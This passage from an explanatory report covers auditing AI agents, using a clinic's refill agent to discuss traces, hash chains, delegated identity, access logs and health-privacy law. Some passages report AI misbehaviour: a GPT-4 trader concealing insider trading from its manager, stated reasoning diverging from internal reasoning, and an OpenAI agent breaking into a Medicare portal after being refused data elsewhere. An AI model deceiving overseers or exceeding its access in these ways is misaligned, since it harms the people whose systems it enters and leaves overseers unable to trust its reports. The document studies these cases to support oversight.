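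| Inputs and retrieved documents | What did the agent know? | Medication list with two drugs; letter adding spironolactone |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did it ask other software, and what came back? | Sent lisinopril and atorvastatin; "no serious interaction" |
| Policy checks | Which rules did software enforce? | "Interaction check completed": passed |
| Errors and retries | Did anything fail or get blocked first? | First call timed out; the retry sent the same two names |
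| Final action | What changed outside the agent? | Prescription sent at 09:31:20; pharmacy's confirmation number |
| Reviewer's identity | Who approved it, and with what authority? | Named physician, licensed to prescribe |
| Reviewer's view | What could she have noticed? | Drug, dose and "no serious interaction"; letter behind an unopened link |
| Reviewer's decision, reason and time spent | What did she decide, and how carefully? | Approved; "stable dose"; 11 seconds |

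An investigator could establish from this that the agent received the letter and left the new drug out of the interaction check, against its instructions. The physician's screen showed the letter only as a link, which she didn't open. The policy check was also weak, because it confirmed that the interaction check had taken place but didn't compare drug names. The trace doesn't show who is legally to blame or what the physician read in the 11 seconds her screen was open.

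If the log lacked two fields, the retrieved documents and the reviewer's view, the investigator couldn't tell whether the agent received the letter at 09:14, even though it is in the patient's file today. If it did, the agent overlooked a drug, but if it didn't, the fault may lie in the connection to the record system. She also couldn't tell whether the physician had a link to the letter or no access to it at all. With the other ten fields intact, the log would still look nearly complete to someone counting entries.

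Nian and colleagues formalize this point. They consider rules that software can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Each check has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log is inconclusive. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps records, the result is always inconclusive, however many events the log contains.

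A trace should record what the model received at each step, as well as which prompt the run started with. When a run gets long, the software around the model often replaces older material with a summary, which can drop instructions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. So the clinic's prompt file might contain the rule about letters even though the model no longer had it when it checked the drugs.

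Shah and Kathrotia also tested which fields matter most for finding the cause of a failure. They planted faults in 120 agent runs and tried to trace each failure back to the step that caused it. With their full records, they identified the right step in 98.3% of runs, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. Removing the links that show where content came from lowered the full-record figure to 48.3%, while removing approvals and the identifiers of saved system states instead lowered it to 65.0%. They chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so a clinic should expect worse results, but the links are clearly worth keeping.

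### Who approved the version that was running?

A trace of one run doesn't show why the clinic was using that version of the agent. Ojewale and colleagues propose a lifecycle audit trail, which puts technical events and human decisions in one chronological record. The technical events include training, testing, deployment and changes of settings. The human decisions are approvals, waivers that allow an exception to a normal control, and attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact, such as that a test was complete.

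The record of each decision lists its owner, the reason, the model or deployment it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. Suppose the clinic's medical director approved the refill agent only for patients whose drugs had not changed in six months. The investigator could compare that condition with the cardiologist's letter and see that the refill fell outside the approval. If the trail also included a waiver that lifted the condition for a month because staff were short, she would know who signed it and when it expired.

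All events share a short set of fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program acting, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, and further details. An organisation can add rules for risky uses, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. The shared identifiers let an investigator retrieve every event recorded for one deployment between two dates.

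Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version and describe its overhead as modest, but they publish no measurements. They point out that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If errors rose a week after a prompt change, someone would still have to test whether the change caused them. Nian and colleagues observe that the trail's event types cover the model's lifecycle but not an agent's retries or handovers to other agents. The clinic would therefore need both records, joined by the deployment identifier.

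### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure in which the makers of an agent system answer six questions about its records. The clinic could ask its vendor to fill one in before signing a contract:

| The card asks | A useful answer for the refill agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with full arguments and results |
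| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals, but no handovers to other agents |
| Which rules can software check from the record? | "A physician approved before sending", but not "the refill was appropriate" |
| Whom can the record hold responsible? | The agent and the approving physician, but not the supplier of the drug database |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signed entries, linked by hashes |
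| What happens if logs are missing? | The clinic compares the pharmacy's records with the patient's file |

The card is useful because these answers reveal gaps. Without it, a vendor could advertise "full audit logging" and leave the customer to discover the gaps after an accident. Somebody still has to check the answers, because the card is only a disclosure.

Nian and colleagues use tests of Aegis to show that good records can be kept with little delay. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. For a run with 27 tool calls, the average in *PhysicianBench*, this adds about a fifth of a second. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If such mistakes were independent, about 28%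 of 27-call runs would have at least one harmless call flagged, and dealing with those flags would take staff far more time than the logging adds.

Shah and Kathrotia measured 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second per record, depending on the type, and an average size of about 524 bytes. At 30 records per refill, the clinic's 2,000 monthly refills would produce around 31 megabytes a month. Full copies of letters and screens would take more space, and checks that call a language model would take much more time.

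Both sets of measurements come from tools that the researchers or their colleagues built. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system using all parts of their framework.

### Shared formats

If vendors name their fields differently, an outsider has to decode each log before comparing them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring data, is developing common field names for monitoring generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model or tool call. According to the database company Greptime (2026), recent versions added details of tool calls, as well as spans for document retrieval and whole workflows.

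OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. The project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. A clinic that adopts them should record which version it uses, or it may have trouble reading its own logs in three years.

OpenTelemetry's conventions were designed to help engineers find faults, but an investigator needs more information. Shah and Kathrotia found that the spans record times, components and tool-call identifiers but leave out how far the agent should trust each source, what a summary dropped and how many times the agent used one approval. Spans in this format led to the right step in only 10.8% of the planted failures. A vendor can add fields for the missing information, but other companies' software may not recognize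 them.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard 24970 on AI system logging, describes a log entry as typically including the time, source, event type, content and severity. Risk determines which events an organisation logs and how often. The system's documentation must justify those choices and explain what happens if the log runs out of space. Under this approach, the clinic would have to decide from its own risk assessment that every drug name belongs in the log.

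The international standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, already calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but still lists the European version as a final draft. The European standard meant to support the AI Act's logging duties, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. CEN-CENELEC opened it for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

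### What does a hash chain prove?

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint. A hash chain uses this to make a log tamper-evident, so that people can detect later changes. For each entry e_i, the software computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

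where H is the hash function and h_{i−1} is the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, the last one depends on the whole log.

Suppose someone at the clinic alters the second of three entries so that the interaction check appears to have included spironolactone. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened:

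| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Lookup returned a letter adding spironolactone | 4f2a | 4f2a |
| e_2 | Check sent lisinopril and atorvastatin (altered to add spironolactone) | 91c7 | d03e |
| e_3 | Agent approved the renewal | b65d | 2a18 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at e_2. If the culprit also replaces 91c7 with d03e, the mismatch moves to e_3, because b65d no longer follows from the entry before it. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

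The chain shows only that the entries still match their fingerprints. If the software never logged the physician's first refusal, the chain will have no gap to reveal the omission. If the agent wrote "all drugs checked" after checking only two, the chain will preserve that false statement. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the surrounding software write each record, as the event happens, to a store the agent can't modify.

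A chain also can't stop someone who controls the whole log from tampering with it. The clinic's administrator could alter e_2, recalculate both later fingerprints and present a consistent chain ending in 2a18. She could also delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. Digital signatures help if she doesn't have the signing key, but the clinic would usually have it. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint from somewhere the clinic doesn't control, such as the external timestamping service Ojewale and colleagues suggest. If the clinic had deposited b65d there on the evening of the refill, the investigator would see that a rewritten chain ending in 2a18 didn't match. Changes made before the deposit would still go undetected, so hourly deposits leave the clinic less time to alter entries undetected than monthly ones.

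### The agent's own explanation

Many traces include the model's reasoning, which may not be the actual reason for the decision. Ren and colleagues consider this reasoning worth recording but call it "a claim to test, not a record". They describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on that information, and it usually concealed this when it reported to its manager.

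Later evidence also suggests that a model's stated reasoning can be an unreliable record of its decision. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest in which six models traded real money, every order came with a written justification, yet in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. Ren and colleagues' November 2026 survey also covers a study of financial classification in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match what had driven their answers. Training can widen this gap. When developers reward a model for profitable trades or well-structured arguments, they also shape its reasoning text, which may come to read well without describing how the model reached its decision.

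More faithful reasoning wouldn't show that an agent behaved well either. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, the model with the most faithful reasoning still set prices above the competitive level. This evidence comes from finance, and a refill agent may misstate its reasons more or less often, but the clinic can't know how often without checking.

Suppose the agent in the disputed refill wrote "no interactions with the patient's current medicines". The tool call doesn't support this, since it contains only two of the three drugs. The sentence also doesn't explain why the third drug is missing. The agent may have misread the letter, taken it for a proposal, or lost it when the software summarised the run. The clinic should still keep the agent's statement, because it may have influenced the physician and because it gives the investigator specific claims to check.

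### Running the agent again

An investigator can't reliably check a logged decision by giving the agent the same inputs again, because the agent may decide differently. Ren and colleagues cite a test that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The strongest models repeated their decisions 50–96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20–42% accurate. If the refill agent repeats its decision 80% of the time, one replay in five will differ from the log even if nobody has tampered with anything.

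Other differences between a replay and the original run are easier to prevent. Vendors update hosted models without notice, so a log entry that gives only a product name doesn't identify which version was running. The patient's file has also changed since that morning. A useful replay needs the exact model version and settings, and it should give the agent the recorded tool results. Connecting the agent to the live systems would give it newer data and might send the patient another prescription.

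Many replays are more informative than one. The investigator could run the agent 50 times with spironolactone named only in the letter and 50 times with it in the medication list. If the agent checks the drug in five runs of the first set and 48 of the second, it probably tends to miss drugs named only in letters. That finding would help the clinic look for other affected patients, although it wouldn't prove what happened inside the model on the original run. The clinic can't do this test if the vendor has withdrawn the version used in that run.

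### Sampling, sub-agents and outside vendors

Companies often keep only a sample of their monitoring data to save money. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but a clinic that keeps a random 10% of its traces has a 90% chance of lacking the trace of the disputed refill. If the agent and the drug checker each sample 10% independently, both halves of the trace survive for only 1% of refills. Keeping every run that raised an error wouldn't help much, because a wrong refill can finish without raising one. The clinic should keep the complete trace of every decision that affects a patient and sample only the performance data.

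Sub-agents create a different gap. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the other agent's delegation of the task. The clinic's main agent might ask a sub-agent to summarise recent letters and receive a summary that omits the new drug. If the clinic keeps only the main agent's trace, the main agent seems to have checked everything it knew about. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording what task, information and permissions the main agent passed on, and what came back. The investigator would also need the sub-agent's own trace to see that it had read the full letter.

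Outside vendors may refuse to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor instead give the clinic a signed pointer, which contains a reference to a particular log entry, the entry's fingerprint and a few harmless details such as the model version. An investigator who later gains access to the log can use the fingerprint to confirm that she has the same entry. The pointer is useless if the vendor has deleted the entry, so the clinic's contract should set a retention period, and the clinic should keep its own copy of every request and reply.

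Researchers are also trying to recover information after logs have been lost. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text as it writes, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent's name, it identified agents with only 21–24% accuracy. The method can't recover the drug names in a lost tool call or show whether a physician approved the call.

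## How is an agent's access to personal data recorded?

An access log records who or what read, changed or exported personal data, whose data it was, when it happened, and for what purpose. A trace covers a single run, so it suits questions about one decision. When a patient asks who has opened her file, the clinic's privacy officer searches the access log instead. The answer may be wrong if an agent used a doctor's account, or incomplete if the agent read a copy of the data that the log doesn't cover.

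### Agents that use a doctor's login

Suppose the refill agent signs in with the physician's password. The log shows her opening the patient's file at 09:14:05, although she was examining someone else. If the agent opened psychiatric notes it didn't need, she appears to have opened them. She could also look up a neighbour's file herself and blame the agent.

A shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, causes a different problem. If the refill agent, the billing system and the appointment software all sign in as "integration-service", the log doesn't show which of them read the file or whose request prompted it.

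NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, particularly where organisations share health information. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the identity of the person or system operating it.

Hospitals often let agents act under clinicians' identities, according to a survey that the access management company Imprivata published in September 2026. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that a research firm questioned 250 US health care leaders for the survey. In clinical workflows, 35% of their organisations ran agents under "delegated clinical identity", 16% used only service accounts, and 46% used a mix. "Delegated clinical identity" could cover both an agent that borrows a doctor's login and one whose credential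 identifies both the agent and the doctor, so readers can't tell from the survey how many logs record the wrong actor.

In the same survey, 72% of the leaders said people in their organisations at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Yet 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do. Imprivata (2026) has a commercial interest in such findings, since in March it launched a product for managing agents' identities. Brinsa adds that the survey report gives no response rate and doesn't explain how the firm recruited participants, so its percentages are a rough guide.

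### A credential that names the agent and the person

A delegated identity is a credential that names both the agent that acts and the person or organisation it acts for. A clinic can create one with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to other software without sharing passwords. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify the relevant extension in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. For the refill agent, it could work like this:

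1. The physician signs in and authorises the refill service. The clinic's identity system issues a subject token, a signed digital pass that represents her.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate pass, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the clinic's authorisation server and asks to read medication lists and letters in the records system.
4. The server checks both tokens. The physician's token may contain a "may_act" claim, which names who may act for her.
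5. The server issues a new token that works only for the records system and expires soon.
6. The records system checks the new token, allows or refuses the request, and writes both names in its log.

The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "aud": "records.clinic.example",
  "sub": "physician-031",
  "act": { "sub": "refill-agent" },
  "scope": "medications.read letters.read"
}
```

Here "sub" identifies the physician, whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" claim identifies the agent. If the agent sends only the physician's token in the third step, the new token will identify only her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the records system can't distinguish the agent from the physician. A vendor could truthfully advertise "OAuth token exchange" and still leave the clinic with a log that identifies the wrong actor. The specification covers tokens,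 not logs, so a records system could also receive both names and save only one.

The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the physician leaves the clinic and its staff cancel her token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. The tokens in the specification's examples last a minute and an hour, but one that lasted a month would let the agent read files in her name after she had left.

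When one agent passes work to another, the new token can record the chain of actors, with the current actor in the outer "act" claim and earlier actors nested inside it. The records system must decide whether to allow a request using only the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, so an investigator can use them, but the system may not refuse a request because it distrusts one of them.

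The chain may be unreliable even for investigators. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain across several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient sees. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) addresses inconsistencies in how existing standards represent the person, the agent and the registered software. Both proposals are drafts.

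Naming a person in every token reduces that person's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If the refill agent sent the physician's name to an outside drug checker with each query, the checker's owner could gradually learn what she prescribes. Jones and colleagues recommend including as little data as possible, and sometimes only a pseudonym. The clinic could send the checker a code instead of the physician's name and keep the key that links the two.

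In 2026, NIST worked on how to apply such standards to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a planned demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how to grant only the necessary access when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it published a post on design principles for agent identity systems. The demonstration project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

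### One row of an access log

The refill agent's lookup would leave very different rows in the log depending on how it signed in:

| Field | With the physician's login | With a delegated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | None | Refill agent, prompt 12 |
| Person represented | Physician 031, shown as the reader | Physician 031 |
| Data subject | Patient 20417 | Patient 20417 |
| Fields returned | "Chart opened" | Drug names, doses and start dates; full text of two letters |
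| Purpose | "Treatment", filled in by default | Treatment, refill request 5530 |
| Permission decision | Allowed for any physician | Allowed under the refill rule, which excludes psychiatric notes |
| Time | 09:14:05 | 09:14:05 |
| Trace identifier | None | Run 8841, step 2 |

The trace identifier lets the privacy officer find the decision for which the agent accessed the data. The log should also list the fields returned, because "chart opened" could mean one drug name or 20 years of notes. It should not copy the contents of those fields, because it would then become another store of medical data.

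The purpose field is the easiest to fill in badly, because an agent that writes its own reason can produce a plausible one for any access. The software that starts the run should instead copy the purpose from the refill request, which existed before the agent read anything. The log should also include refused requests, since an agent that repeatedly requests psychiatric notes needs attention even if it never gets them.

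### Following a letter out of the database

The log of the clinic's main database covers only reads from that database, but an agent often gets personal data from somewhere else. Suppose the cardiologist's letter that adds spironolactone also mentions that the patient once took antidepressants. Its contents could travel as follows:

| Where the data goes | What the database log shows | What the clinic must also record |
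|---|---|---|
| Search index | One bulk read by indexing software, the night the letter arrived | The passages each search returned, whose they were, and which agent searched for whom |
| Model's context | Nothing | The documents and versions in each request to the model, and the company that received them |
| Summary | Nothing, unless the agent saves it in the patient's file | The source documents, and where the summary went |
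| Stored memory | Nothing | Who wrote the entry and from what, then every later read and its purpose |
| Sub-agent | Nothing, unless it queries the database itself | The text it received, and the identities of both agents |

A search index is a copy of documents arranged so that software can find relevant passages quickly. Once the letter is in the index, the refill agent can read it without querying the database, so each search needs its own permission check and log entry. The entry should name the patient each passage belongs to. A search for one patient might return a letter about another with a similar name, and an entry that listed only the intended patient would hide the mistake.

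The index might return ten passages, of which the software passes three to the model. The clinic should record both lists to show which passages left the index and which of those could have influenced the decision. The model's context is all the text it receives with a request. If an outside company runs the model, putting the letter in the context also sends the letter to that company.

Access to personal data is harder to record with summaries and memory because the agent has written new text. It might save "history of depression" as a note for future runs, and an appointment agent might read that note six months later. If the patient asked who had seen her psychiatric history, the database log would show only the earlier access by the indexing software. A memory can also contain something no document states, such as a guess, based on her medications, that she has heart failure.

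The clinic can continue the trail by giving each piece of derived text its own identifier and a list of its source documents. A privacy officer could then find every summary, memory and message based on the letter, which would also help if the cardiologist corrected it. These links will overstate some accesses, since a summary of five letters would be linked to all five even if it used facts from only two.

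Standards for recording an agent's access to data are immature. Booth and colleagues want their project to track where an agent's prompts and input data came from, but they exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes records that would trace data access from the user's intention through each delegation to the final action. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on such work (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that a session under the same name took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco.

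Personal data can also reach software without passing through a database. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined a virtual meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital. Brinsa recounts that nobody at the meeting had invited it. It joined through the personal calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript and a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

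A log of the hospital's patient database would not have recorded the disclosure, because the tool got the information by listening to people talk. To trace it, the hospital needed the meeting's attendance list and the email's recipient list. The hospital could have prevented the disclosure by removing the physician from the invitation when the physician's job ended, much as the clinic has to cancel an agent's authority when the person it represents leaves.

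### What US law requires

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, requires clinics and hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems holding electronic health information. They must also regularly review records such as audit logs, though HIPAA doesn't list the fields a log must contain. They must give each user a unique name or number. HIPAA defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and doesn't mention software agents, but a clinic whose agent shares the physician's login would struggle to argue that it can track who did what.

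Patients see little of these logs. HIPAA lets them ask for an accounting of disclosures, which lists when the clinic gave their data to outsiders, who received it, what was shared and why. The accounting leaves out internal access and disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. It would therefore include neither the refill agent's reads nor the prescription the agent sent to the pharmacy.

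In 2009 Congress told the US health department to extend this right to disclosures made through electronic records for treatment, payment and operations. In 2011 the department proposed an "access report" that would have named everyone who opened a patient's electronic record. Hospitals objected to the burden, and the department said in 2018 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

More recent changes have not filled the gap. In January 2025 the department proposed stronger security rules that would require organisations to monitor activity in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised use. These rules would take effect only if the department finalised them. Providers had to follow updated federal rules on addiction treatment records from February 2026. Those rules include a right to an accounting of disclosures, but the department postponed that part until it revises HIPAA's version.

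### What Europeans can learn from the logs

The GDPR doesn't explicitly require organisations to log every read, but they must be able to show that they handle data lawfully and securely. Poor logs were a legal risk for hospitals even before the GDPR, under European human rights law. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent accesses and listed them by department, not by person. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had failed to protect her privacy.

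In June 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn from access logs under the GDPR, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S (C-579/21). A customer who also worked at the bank discovered that colleagues had viewed his customer data in late 2013. He asked who they were, when they had looked and why. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, but not to the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank had to take the employees' own rights into account.

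The Court's reasoning suggests how a clinic might answer a patient, although the case was not about AI agents. Software has no privacy to protect, so the clinic could probably tell her when the refill agent read her medication list and for which request. It could leave out the physician's name unless the patient needed it. It is less clear what the clinic owes her if the agent acted outside its instructions, because the ruling on names covers employees who followed their instructions.

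Unlike an employee, a company that runs the model for the clinic is a recipient under the GDPR, because the definition includes companies that process data on the clinic's behalf. In January 2023 the Court held in a case about the Austrian postal service (C-154/21) that people can usually learn who actually received their data. A clinic that doesn't log which vendor received a letter may therefore be unable to answer a valid request.

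The European Health Data Space regulation, which became law in 2025, goes further for electronic health records. Patients will be able to see which health care provider or other individuals accessed their data through the new services, what they accessed, and when. The regulation also requires record systems to include a standard logging component. These rules apply from March 2029 for prescriptions and patient summaries, and from March 2031 for test results and some other records.

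The regulation's minimum log contents include the provider and individuals involved, the categories of data, the time and the data's origin. They don't include the purpose or a separate entry for software acting on someone's behalf. A system could therefore record the refill agent's access under the physician's name, without a reason, and still include every required field. The component may also log a group of events as one entry, which saves space but could record an agent's 15 reads as a single line.

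### Health-record formats for access and origin

FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health records, has one format for access events and another for where a record came from. The access format, AuditEvent, can list the people and software involved, the purpose, the patient, the records or search query, and whether the request succeeded. FHIR uses "agent" for any participant, including a person, so counting "agents" in these logs does not give the number of AI agents.

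The Provenance format describes how a particular record came to exist. A Provenance entry for the lisinopril prescription could name the refill agent, state in its "onBehalfOf" field that the agent acted for the physician, and cite the medication list and the cardiologist's letter as sources. The clinic could use the same format for the agent's summaries to link them to their source documents.

Neither format alone solves the problem of indirect access. Many of the fields are optional, and search indexes and memory stores often come from general software companies whose products don't produce FHIR records. The clinic would have to generate these records itself and add the trace identifier as an extra detail.

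### Finding improper access

Hospitals have long reviewed staff access by checking emergency overrides, looking for unusual behaviour, and looking for a recorded reason for each access.

An emergency override, often called "breaking the glass", lets a clinician open a record she normally can't see if she gives a reason, which a privacy officer checks afterwards. This works only if overrides are rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff at a Norwegian hospital used them too often to count as exceptions. Many of the reasons were missing or uninformative, so auditing the log for misuse was not feasible. An agent could supply a well-written reason every time, but that would be no better evidence that the access was justified. The refill agent should have no override and should escalate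 to a person when it needs a restricted record.

Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that differs from a user's past behaviour or from that of similar users, such as a nurse opening the file of a patient on another ward. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group, recommends treating agents as a new category of insider with their own behavioural baselines, according to Imprivata (2026). An agent's baseline may shift whenever someone changes its prompt or model, so a clinic should expect false alarms after an update. It should also have someone check the new pattern before training the detector on it. Otherwise, a new version that opens every patient's psychiatric notes would soon look normal.

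Explanation-based auditing looks for the reason for each access in the hospital's own data, which usually contains it. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the patient's file. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that finds general patterns of this kind and groups staff who work together. On data from the University of Michigan Health System, the method explained more than 94% of accesses, so a privacy officer could concentrate on the rest.

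An explanation shows that there was a reason for the access, but not that the access was necessary. A refill request explains why the agent opened the patient's file, but it would also seem to explain why the agent read her psychiatric notes. For agents, the clinic should therefore check that the request matches the fields read as well as the patient, since an agent with a genuine task can still read too much, as the assistants in *AgentSCOPE* did.

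### Thousands of reads

Suppose the refill agent makes 15 reads per request, or 30,000 a month. If explanation-based auditing left 6% of these unexplained, the privacy officer would have 1,800 reads to examine, which would take 30 hours at a minute each. An anomaly detector that wrongly flagged 1% of reads would add 300.

However, an agent's reads should be easier to explain than a doctor's because every run starts with a recorded request. Software can check whether each read concerned the patient in the request, happened during the run and returned only permitted fields. Nearly every legitimate read should pass, so the clinic should investigate any read that fails and either correct the rule or treat the read as a breach. The clinic can also group the 30,000 reads into 2,000 runs, which makes it practical to review a random sample.

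Simple volume limits need rethinking, because opening 95 files in a day might suggest snooping by a member of staff but is normal for the refill agent. If the agent shares the physician's login, its reads can also obscure hers. She might make 40 reads a day herself, and her one look at a neighbour's file would be logged under the same name as more than 1,400 reads by the agent.

The clinic can give the agent access to only one patient's file per run, which limits the damage before anyone reviews the log. A token for patient 20417 would not open any other patient's file, even if a letter contained a malicious instruction to collect them all.

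### The breach of a Medicare data portal

Access logs may fail to identify an agent that gets in without an account. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a private account or password.

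The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

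Disclosure was slow at several points. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, through an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

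OpenAI had records of the run, but nobody acted on them for nearly two months. An automatic check for repeated refusals followed by a successful request might have alerted someone sooner. At Services Australia, no account was involved, so a log organised by username would have had no useful name to record. To confirm OpenAI's assurance about personal data, the agency would need its own record of which files left the server.

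### Protecting the traces

The traces used to hold an agent accountable also copy patients' data. A full trace of the refill contains the cardiologist's letter, the medication list and the physician's screen, so 2,000 traces a month amount to a second set of medical records. Engineers, vendors and reviewers may want to open these traces, and many of them would have no right to open the original records.

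Removing sensitive text before storage is the safest option for privacy, but it can destroy evidence. If redaction software deleted every drug name, nobody could discover that the agent had left spironolactone out of the interaction check. The clinic could instead keep the full text in a restricted, encrypted store and redact what each person sees. An engineer might see "DRUG_3" in the letter and notice that it was absent from the tool call, without learning which drug it was. This works only if each drug has the same placeholder throughout the trace. Redaction also won't fully hide the patient's identity, because a rare illness or an unusual sequence of dates can reveal it.

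A trace should not contain passwords or access tokens, even if access to it is restricted. NIST's August post lists logs among the places where organisations often leave these credentials unprotected. Anyone who copied a working token from the refill trace might be able to read the patient's file directly, and the access log would show the agent as the reader.

Reviewers need to see different parts of the record depending on their task. The physician who judges the refill needs the letter and the drug names, while an engineer investigating a timeout may need only times and error codes. A reviewer of rejected job applicants needs their qualifications but usually not their home addresses. If an engineer has to see the full text, the clinic can require a reason and grant access to that one trace for a few hours.

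Each time someone opens a trace, the clinic should log it as access to the patient's data, with the reviewer's name, the purpose and the fields shown. It should log access by software too. A language model judge that scores every refill reads 2,000 patients' data a month, and if an outside company runs it, that company also receives the data. Under the reasoning in the Pankki S case, a patient who asks when and why the clinic consulted her data should probably hear about the reviews as well as the refill. Someone other than the reviewers should control this log, so that a reviewer who opens a colleague's trace out of curiosity can't delete the entry.

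## What does an auditor test, and what must be ready beforehand?

An auditor tests whether an organisation reviewed its agent as it had promised throughout a stated period. The organisation has to collect most of the evidence while the agent is running, because nobody can recreate a missing log entry afterwards. A clean audit does not show whether the agent's decisions were right, unless the auditor also checks some of them against the facts.

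### Criteria, scope and assurance

An audit starts with criteria, the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge the evidence. ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than financial accounts, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, according to the accountancy firm MHA. An auditor can test "A physician reviews every escalated case before the prescription goes out", but "The clinic oversees its agent appropriately" would fail because two auditors could read the same records and disagree. Even precise criteria can be slanted, as with Doctronic's 97% agreement rate, which counted a renewal as agreed if either of two physicians approved it. An auditor who accepted that definition could confirm the figure without learning much about safety.

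The clinic and the auditor also agree on the scope and period, such as all the refill agent's decisions from April to September 2026. Scope also matters when a vendor offers an audit report as reassurance. Many software companies commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. The report for QuesTek Innovations (2025), a materials technology company, covers only the security criteria. A similar report from the refill agent's vendor might cover passwords and backups but not missed diuretics.

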